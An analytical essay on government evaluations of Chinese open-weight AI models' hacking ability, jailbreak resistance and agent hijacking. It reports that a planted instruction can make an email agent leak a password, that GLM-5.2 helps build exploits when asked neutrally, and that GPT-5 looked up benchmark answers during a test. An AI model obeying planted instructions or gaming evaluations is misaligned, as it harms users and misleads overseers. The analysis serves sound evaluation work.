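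For the political test, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading narratives associated with the Chinese Communist Party. NIST's headline result was that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. Ticong gives V3.1's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The fourfold difference fits the Chinese answers, but the English ratio is closer to two.

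### Did CAISI find a dangerous capability?

This evidence does not show that DeepSeek's models have dangerous capabilities. The hijacking and jailbreak results concern the user's security and the model's safeguards, and the findings on cost, downloads and political narratives are even less relevant. The cyber benchmarks are the most relevant, and DeepSeek scored below the US models on them.

The most useful comparison is with gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published in August and which scored higher than V3.1 on both CVE-Bench and Cybench. An attacker who wanted a free model to help with hacking in September 2025 would have done better to download the American one and remove its refusals. On these two tests, DeepSeek hadn't given attackers any capability they didn't already have.

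A model's lag behind GPT-5 is also a strange measure of danger, because it doesn't show whether either model is capable enough to cause harm. Defenders need to know what the model can do and how fast that is changing. DeepSeek's score on Cybench rose from 16.7% with R1 in January to 40% with V3.1 in August. That rise was probably the most important security result in CAISI's data, but NIST's summary mentions only how far DeepSeek trailed the American models.

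CAISI may also have underestimated the models. Daily Security Review says developers' own scores tended to be higher than CAISI's, particularly in software engineering, and that CAISI attributed this to differences in tools, token budgets and the software around the model. If so, V3.1 can do more than CAISI measured, though better elicitation could raise the American models' scores too.

NIST warned that DeepSeek's shortcomings may pose a risk to "U.S. national security", but it linked that risk to security weaknesses and censorship in increasingly popular models. Its concern was that Americans were building on an unreliable product. DeepSeek had already acknowledged in *Nature* that jailbreaks worked on R1, so Beijing would probably have learned little from the jailbreak result.

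### The Commerce Secretary's version

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the release to announce that "American AI dominates" and said DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In a separate X post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said that letting adversaries control AI posed serious risks to American security.

CAISI was much more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk quotes its disclaimers that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known methodological limitations. CAISI also called the results preliminary. Government agencies fairly routinely attach this kind of language to product tests, so I wouldn't read it as a rebuke to Lutnick. But his conclusion about foreign AI in general goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested only three models from one Chinese company. And DeepSeek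 doesn't control a copy of V3.1 running on someone else's server.

Politicians and lobbyists followed Lutnick's lead. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids" because they were easy to subvert, repeated party narratives and were spreading fast. These concerns don't depend on DeepSeek being good at hacking. A ban on government devices is a reasonable response to a product that leaks login codes, but it wouldn't stop criminals from downloading and using the same model.

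### The criticisms

The fullest attack on the report was *The Demonization of DeepSeek* by Eric Hartford, who makes Dolphin, a family of models without the usual refusals, and so has a stake in the argument. Hartford called the report a political hit piece and complained that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, such as Llama or Mistral. This is wrong, because CAISI included gpt-oss, but he has a point about the narrow selection. Llama 3.1 had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. In a later public competition, attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% of attempts and DeepSeek V3.1 in 5.4%. Choosing GPT-5 and Opus 4 was fair in that a government buyer mostly wants to know how DeepSeek compares with the best available alternative, but that doesn't justify treating those two models as representative of American AI.

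Hartford also objected to private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce. But models can look up the answers to public ones. CAISI caught GPT-5 looking up Cybench solutions online three times, and found no such case for R1 or R1-0528. Three looked-up answers could account for at most 7.5 percentage points in a single run of 40 tasks, far less than the 33-point gap between GPT-5 and V3.1. Readers who distrust the private tests can still check the cyber result on the public ones. They have less evidence to check for the political test, which CAISI designed itself.

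His most practical complaint was that NIST didn't clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model on your own computer, which doesn't. He invited readers to run the model with a network monitor open and see that it sends nothing. He's right that the report contains no evidence of spyware or backdoors. But his experiment wouldn't detect hijacking. A planted instruction can make an agent with email access send a password to a stranger, even if the agent runs entirely on its owner's computer.

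The assessment also mixes political narratives with security risks. Hartford argued that a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese perspectives, that this isn't a security flaw, and that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. CAISI can reply that studying party narratives was part of its assignment under the AI Action Plan, and a school or newspaper choosing a model would want to know about them. Those reasons justify the test, but not reporting its result under the same "risks" headline as malware.

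The charge of protectionism is harder to dismiss. Lutnick's department promotes American business, and CAISI's listed duties include helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. CAISI also had no obvious need to compare costs in a report on security risks. Still, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make the measurements false, and anyone can download the same weights and try to check CAISI's results. METR and Anthropic had already found that R1 was behind the leading American models. CAISI has also published results that embarrass American companies or help Chinese ones, including GPT-5's cheating and V4's lower costs. On balance, the measurements look more trustworthy than the way NIST and Lutnick presented them.

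Tom's Hardware raised a simpler problem, which was that some of the results might already be out of date because DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp that same week. This would be a serious objection for a paid service, but it is less serious for open weights because people keep using old versions for as long as they like.

### The Chinese response

The coverage by Axios, Tom's Hardware, MeriTalk and Ticong contains no comment from DeepSeek, the Chinese embassy, the foreign ministry or Chinese state media. The outlets may have missed a response in Chinese. NIST's announcement doesn't mention notifying DeepSeek or the Chinese government, or asking either for comment.

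Some Chinese engineers were working on the same weakness independently of CAISI. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University had produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better. Their work suggests that the technical details of CAISI's jailbreak tests would have interested people in China, even if the government there had nothing to say about them.

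### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's next published test of a Chinese model had much the same format. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and NIST published the results on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics.

On Cybench, one of the two cyber tests, Kimi scored exactly the same as V3.1, and gpt-oss remained ahead of both models. On the other, CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5%, nearly 14 points above V3.1 and 8 above gpt-oss. That was the highest score among the open-weight models in the table, though still well behind GPT-5 and Opus 4. This is closer to a dangerous-capability finding than anything in the DeepSeek report, but a gain on only one of the two benchmarks isn't enough to justify alarm.

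To measure censorship, CAISI used a larger set of questions and a new score, the average share of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, and 7% in English. These figures aren't comparable with the percentages in the September report. NIST's summary gives no hijacking or jailbreak results, although those tests produced the most alarming results for DeepSeek.

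NIST's announcement included no statement from Lutnick and didn't mention risks in its title. Kimi was also much less popular. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

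## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: how far behind, and how dangerous

For its next report on DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) tested the company's new open-weight model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. The report, published on 1 May, estimated a frontier gap of about eight months. This gap is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that matches it. CAISI based the estimate on V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. V4 Pro was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

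The published results cover capabilities and cost but include no tests of jailbreaks, agent hijacking or biology questions, so they don't show how readily V4 Pro would help someone do harm. The table gives each model's percentage score on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The last row is CAISI's combined score.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
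|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 difficult hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting software tools in another programming language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning puzzles) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
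| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of these benchmarks. On the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2) it is 33 to 39 points behind.

### Item response theory

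These scores are hard to combine fairly, because going from 50% to 55% on a test is usually much easier than going from 94% to 99%, and not every model has taken every test. CAISI therefore uses an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from exam research, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Software estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It has to estimate both together, because it judges a model's ability by the difficulty of the tasks the model solves, and judges that difficulty by the ability of the models that fail them.

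If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, the model's chance of solving the task on CAISI's scale is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As with chess ratings, each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. An extra 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which CAISI rounds to three.

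Odds are easy to confuse with probability. If V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving a task, it succeeds once for every four failures, so its odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Opus 4.6 scores almost exactly 200 points higher, which roughly triples the odds to 0.79, or about a 44% chance (0.79 ÷ 1.79). Reading "three times the odds" as "three times as likely" would give 60%. For a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the same mistake would give Opus 4.6 an impossible 150% chance instead of the correct 76%.

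CAISI converts points into months by finding the date when American models had reached the same ability. If GPT-5 scored close to V4 Pro's 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, or about two weeks at that rate. But that margin doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, and a different set could easily move the result by months.

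The method also gives each model a single ability score that covers both hacking and mathematics. This fits V4 Pro badly, because it equals GPT-5.5 in one mathematics competition but solves fewer than half as many hacking puzzles. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, so cyber counted for a fifth of the total. V4 Pro's cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI tested it on only some of the puzzles and used a statistical model to fill in the rest. The eight-month figure is therefore a poor measure of how far V4 Pro lags in hacking.

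### The dispute over the eight months

DeepSeek's benchmark results suggested a much smaller gap than CAISI had found. By CAISI's reading, they put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged a longer lag of roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

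The most detailed criticism came from the newsletter Interconnects. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attributed the size of the gap CAISI reported to the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly. They noted that CAISI had extrapolated the result on CTF-Archive-Diamond, that PortBench was private, and that CAISI had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

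The first complaint is the strongest, because V4 Pro has no other cyber score in the table. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 matters less, because CAISI scored every model on it in the same way. Dropping the three disputed benchmarks and relying on the other six would also be a mistake, because GPT-5.5 scores at least 96% on four of those six and has almost no room to pull ahead.

A Hacker News commenter called ollin read the results as a sign that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but also gave a less charitable reading, in which the US government was reporting that American models do best on benchmarks only the US government can run. Of the nine benchmarks, only PortBench fits that description. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government, developed ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, although ollin counted it as private. Outsiders have to take PortBench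 on trust, at least until CAISI publishes the details it has promised.

Keeping PortBench private stops developers from training on its answers. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on the results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking, but the benchmarks may still happen to suit American models.

GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, outperformed Opus 4.6 on one private test, though Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat it. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, used ten hacking scenarios built from unpublished vulnerabilities that he and his colleagues had found, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. He was replying to a memorandum about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In it, the White House had said that distilled models only appear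 comparable "on select benchmarks". Lebovic's sample is tiny, but his result suggests that Chinese models' good scores aren't all a product of training for well-known tests.

Other indices show a smaller gap. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks, using a related statistical method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Brand and Lambert, the index has put open models roughly three to seven months behind closed ones since R1. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months, using outside data. These figures compare open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the best open models have mostly been Chinese.

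Brand and Lambert think both CAISI and Epoch measure models in too simple a set-up. For coding tasks, the tester gives the model a command line and a fixed budget of tokens, whereas real users run it inside products such as Claude Code, and developers train their models for such products. A better set-up would help the American models too, so it isn't clear whether the gap would grow or shrink. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

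Eight months is therefore at or just above the top of the range of other estimates for overall ability. The differences are fairly small, and all of the estimates put V4 Pro behind the best American models.

### What V4 Pro costs

CAISI's cost comparison was more favorable to DeepSeek than the one in 2025. CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, so these figures exclude the cost of tasks that either model failed.

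Differences in price explain some of the variation. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but less for output and about a fifth as much for input that its servers had recently processed. An AI agent rereads its own history at every step, so the price of recently processed input can matter a great deal.

A low price can also make a weaker model more dangerous, because an attacker can afford more attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every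 time, and noisy failures may alert the victim.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In a report dated 8 July and published on 17 July, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found it comparable overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and comparable in cyber to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. CAISI based the cyber figure on a separate scale fitted only to cyber benchmarks, which makes it far more useful for judging danger than the eight-month figure for V4 Pro.

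This was a change from September 2025, when the American gpt-oss beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both of CAISI's cyber tests. CAISI thought China's GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, so an attacker looking for a free model in June 2026 would probably have done best with it.

Z.ai had published no results on cyber, safeguards or agent security. It had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, far below even the older Opus 4.6.

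The report's two main cyber benchmarks gave these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Anthropic did not release its Mythos Preview model to the public. The phrase "similar to Opus 4.6" refers to the combined cyber scale, since Opus 4.6 scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond in May, about seven points above GLM-5.2. With 285 puzzles, a difference of that size could be chance.

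### What ExploitBench measures

ExploitBench is the closest of these tests to real offensive work. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as a success, although a crash is usually an early step in building an attack. They divided the work into 16 milestones in five stages:

1. Reach the faulty code (two milestones).
2. Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash (three).
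3. Gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage (four).
4. Read or change memory outside the sandbox (five).
5. Redirect the program and run code of the attacker's choice (two).

Software checks each milestone. For the memory stages, it plants random values and tests whether the exploit can find or change them. It repeats the check three times so that lucky guesses and empty claims don't count. V8 is a difficult target with its defences switched on, and Google offers a $10,000 bounty for the first working exploit of each of these flaws.

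ExploitBench gives the model the patch, which puts it in the position of an attacker who reads a published fix and targets people who haven't installed it yet. It doesn't test whether the model can discover an unknown flaw.

GLM-5.2's 21.4% is about 3.4 milestones per flaw, if all 16 apply to each. The first two stages contain five. CAISI gives no breakdown by stage, and GLM-5.2 may have gone much further on a few flaws, but on average it seems to have stopped around the point of triggering them. Lee and Brumley's own results show how much is left to do after triggering a flaw. GLM-5.1 triggered 13 of the 41 flaws, gained some control inside the sandbox on three and never got outside it. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18.

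These scores depend on how the test is set up. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software and switched on a feature that prompts a model to continue when it stops early, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Lee and Brumley's. When Lee and Brumley tried prompting models during the test, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. CAISI's limit of 300 messages may also have affected its results. Kang, Gwon and Park later found in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) that two other Chinese open-weight models got considerably further in much longer runs, so GLM-5.2's score is better read as a minimum.

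In June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, Axios reported. This is compatible with CAISI's less favourable result, because finding a flaw and building a working exploit are different skills. eWeek made the same distinction, saying the companies' tests supported a narrow claim about assisted security analysis, not parity with Mythos in building exploits.

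### Refusals and biology

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. That is a big improvement on R1-0528, which answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak in CAISI's 2025 tests, although the two tests used different sets of questions. The jailbreaks also often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI then ran GLM-5.2 on ten ExploitBench tasks and saw no refusals. The model would work on exploits as long as nobody mentioned a malicious purpose.

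Security researchers build exploits for known flaws as part of their job, so a model that refused all such work would be little use to them. But criminals can describe the work in the same neutral terms. GLM-5.2's refusals will stop someone who announces a plan to attack a hospital, but will do little to stop someone who supplies the patch and asks for an exploit.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The report's only tests of biological capability were general science benchmarks, on which GLM-5.2 did well. The report is therefore evidence of weak biology safeguards, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could give real help with a biological weapon.

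In hijacking tests, none of 31 public attacks took over a GLM-5.2 agent. When CAISI used software that searches for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. For a company that wants a model to read its email, GLM-5.2 would be much safer than the DeepSeek models of 2025. This resistance wouldn't deter someone using the model to carry out attacks, who might even benefit from an agent that is hard to hijack.

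### Why CAISI switched off the American filters

CAISI ran its capability tests with the American models' filters off to measure the most those models could do. With the filters on, a blocked request would count as a failed task, so a well-protected model would look weak. For example, if a filter stopped GPT-5.5 on half of the ExploitBench flaws, its score would fall from 40.7% to about 20%, and GLM-5.2 would appear to have caught up.

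CAISI left the trained refusals in place, which could still have lowered some scores. They probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, because it never refused in the ten-task check. The May report on V4 Pro doesn't say whether the American models' filters were on. If they were, the true gap in cyber capability was wider than CAISI's table suggests.

Switching the filters off is the right choice for comparing what two countries' developers have built, but it is misleading about what an attacker can get. A criminal who can't get past the filters can use GLM-5.2's full ability, but only what the filters allow on the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 could therefore be more useful for building exploits, despite being the weaker model.

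### The British estimate

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, website attacks and cryptography. They ranged from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for someone with more than ten years of experience, though only eight were in the hardest group. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months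 older.

The second test used simulated company networks. In one called "The Last Ones", an AI agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The network had no defenders, so a real company with good security would be harder to break into.

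The two ends of the "four to seven months" range are therefore GLM-5.2's results on two different kinds of work, not a margin of error. The range doesn't fully cover V4 Pro. On the network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

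AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. When it repeated the short-task test with the full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens each, the open models still matched the same closed ones. This makes it less likely that a tight token budget caused the gap, but it doesn't rule out gains from better tools or further training. An attacker could also use two open models together. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a post on the blog Dual Use, reports that V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 solve different problems and together matched Opus 4.7 on Lebovic's ten scenarios, although the pair had twice the token budget.

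CAISI and AISI used different tasks, and both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Their agreement makes the four-month figure more convincing than the estimate for V4 Pro, at least for short tasks.

### Behind America and still useful to an attacker

GLM-5.2 could have been months behind the best American models and still capable of helping somebody attack a computer network. The frontier gap compares a model with its competitors, so it doesn't measure the danger, which depends on the targets. Those targets don't become safer when an American company releases a stronger model.

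CAISI's page on V4 Pro gives the eight-month lag in its second sentence and never discusses misuse. Its GLM-5.2 summary, CAISI (2026), begins more usefully by calling GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It then compares the model with older American ones, and mentions its help with exploit development further down, in the part on safeguards. A defender would want to learn in one place that anyone can now download a model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, that it will help build exploits when asked neutrally, and that nobody can withdraw it.

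AISI comes closest to this view, because it treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders who can use that model have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before an open model offers something similar without the same safeguards. A four-month lag is too short for a hospital that takes six months to update its software, even if it sounds like an American success in a race between countries.

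Open models can also fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps, so its four-month lag doesn't show how long an open model would take to match Mythos, and AISI warns against using it that way. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind leading systems. Counting from April, that would put an open equivalent of Mythos between September and November.

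GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was well under half of Mythos Preview's, and the published tests don't show it reliably producing complete exploits against a hardened browser. But it added to the capabilities attackers could download, which CAISI had not shown for the DeepSeek models in 2025. This makes it the first of these cases that could reasonably be called a dangerous-capability finding, though a moderate one. NIST's announcement doesn't mention telling Z.ai or the Chinese government about the finding, before or after publication.

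Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon scored higher than GLM-5.2 in a joint American and British assessment. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, it came third, behind those two, among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai presumably had access only to the public versions of the American models. If their filters blocked some of the tasks, GLM-5.3 would look closer to them than it really was.

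## Kimi K3: an assessment published before the weights were due

Every Chinese model in CAISI's earlier reports was already free to download when CAISI published its results. Moonshot AI instead opened Kimi K3 to users of its own online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking capabilities on 23 July, four days before that deadline, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

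### The eleven days between launch and download

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models released. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described early worry in Washington and Silicon Valley that had little to do with hacking. It pointed to rankings by Arena, which has people compare models' answers blind. Developers on Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (the visible part of a website or app). Two days after the launch, the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 as a local achievement close to the world's best closed models.

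Some commentators were less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models (most likely six) and warned Washington against another panic based on a single ranking. He wrote this on 21 July, when few people had managed to try the model, and was less certain of his estimate than usual.

The two institutes took only a week, compared with a month for CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 and eight months for its first on DeepSeek. Their findings had no visible effect on Moonshot's schedule. *The Moonshot Moment* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Moonshot's staff celebrated the launch at a Beijing nightclub the evening after publication. A day later, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) still showed a countdown to 27 July. *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K3 as U.S.-China AI Tensions Intensify* (Caixin Global, 2026) reported that the weights came out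 late that Monday, as promised. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

Moonshot's customers could already use K3's hacking skills before that Monday, but only on servers the company controlled. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run and retrain the model themselves.

The size of the file limits who can do this. Graham and Xu note in *Kimi's Tightrope* that running K3 yourself takes considerable computing resources, so a lone criminal with a laptop couldn't run it. But a state agency or a well-funded gang could rent the servers.

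### What the institutes found

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two tests that had also been used on GLM-5.2: ExploitBench, which contains 41 browser flaws, and "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The table uses the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

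| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 reached about five of ExploitBench's 16 milestones per flaw, and the American models reached about twelve. So on average, K3 could trigger a flaw but got very little control over the browser afterwards, though it may have gone much further on some flaws than on others.

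In 41 attempts, K3 never reached the last milestone, which is running code of the attacker's choice (the institutes call this arbitrary code execution). This is good evidence that K3 rarely succeeds but weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeded 5% of the time would still fail all 41 attempts about one time in eight.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes don't say whether or how often it refused, and they report no tests with openly malicious requests like those GLM-5.2 mostly refused.

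The weights weren't public yet, so the institutes must have used K3 through Moonshot's service, unless the company gave them private access. If they used the service, the safeguard result covers Moonshot's servers as well as the model. Moonshot could have added filters to those servers, but any that were in place didn't block the work.

NIST's page is now marked "Updated August 12, 2026" but doesn't list any changes. The main results are the same as before. All the figures in the table and the institutes' conclusion about what K3 could attack match what The Decoder reported on 24 July. The page still describes the weights as "slated" for release by 27 July, although they had come out more than two weeks before the update.

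### Inside "The Last Ones"

The later steps in "The Last Ones" take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge than the early ones, so a model that stops at step 17 of 32 has done less than half of the work. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the order of the attack. The attacker scouts the network, breaks into web applications, steals login details and uses them to move from machine to machine. The attacker then reverse-engineers software (works out what a program does without its source code), attacks a command-and-control system, and tampers with the system that automatically builds and ships the company's software. Finally, the attacker copies out the data.

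K3 completed the whole attack within its limit of 100 million tokens in one of ten runs. The institutes concluded that it is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and first gives it network access.

That wording is narrow because the simulation favors the attacker. Nobody monitors the network, and it has no security software. A model that sets off an alarm faces no penalty and can try something else, whereas in a well-run company the same mistake might end the attack at step five. The designers also built in a route to the data, but a real network may have no such route, or may have one that nobody has found.

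One success in ten attempts also gives only a rough estimate of how often K3 would succeed, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 2% would succeed at least once in about 18% of ten-attempt tests, and a model with a rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of them. TechInformed is right that the run shows K3 can complete the path under test conditions, but not how reliably it could attack real companies. Still, an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate.

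Four closed models had already finished the simulation, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. Digital Today reported in the spring that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in two of ten. At the time, AISI described GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Ten runs are too few to distinguish K3's one success from GPT-5.5's two, and GPT-5.5 was only three months older.

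AISI had said that GLM-5.2's results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By July, K3 seems to have repeated part of one of those jumps, but it remained well short of Mythos Preview, which had exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in Lee and Brumley's tests to run its own code.

### Which American models?

The institutes call their results preliminary. K3's "hosting setup" limited them to a small selection of tests, all in cyber, so they report no biology results. They also placed K3 on CAISI's combined cyber scale, but that estimate uses only ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. They sensibly don't convert it into months behind the frontier.

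A bigger problem is that they don't name the American models behind the averages or say how many there are. Shen (2026) pointed this out in the South China Morning Post article *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The omission affects how to interpret the gap, because the unnamed models are probably newer than those in the GLM-5.2 report, which CAISI had published six days earlier. The best ExploitBench score in that report was Mythos Preview's 57.2%, far below this average of 76.2%. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, since GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%, but a three-point rise doesn't look like enough to explain the difference.

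K3 scored less than half as much as those models. Against the older scores, it reached nearly 80% of GPT-5.5's result, or a little over 70% after subtracting three points for the possible change in set-up. That fits the network test, where K3 also came out slightly behind GPT-5.5. It is fair to say that K3 is far behind the best American models but not far behind the best ones of April. The comparison with April's models is more useful to someone defending a network, because some of the flaws that a model could exploit then still remain.

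The American models again ran without their outer filters, so the 76.2% describes something that an ordinary criminal can't get from those companies.

K3's scores may also be slightly too low. AISI thought the same of its July scores for other open models. Zvi observed that K3 uses a lot of tokens, so a fixed token limit may lower its scores more than those of a model that uses fewer. No test before 27 July could show what K3 might do after someone retrained it for hacking.

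AISI said in July that it intended to run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 once the weights were released. The preliminary assessment is the only study of K3 in AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026.

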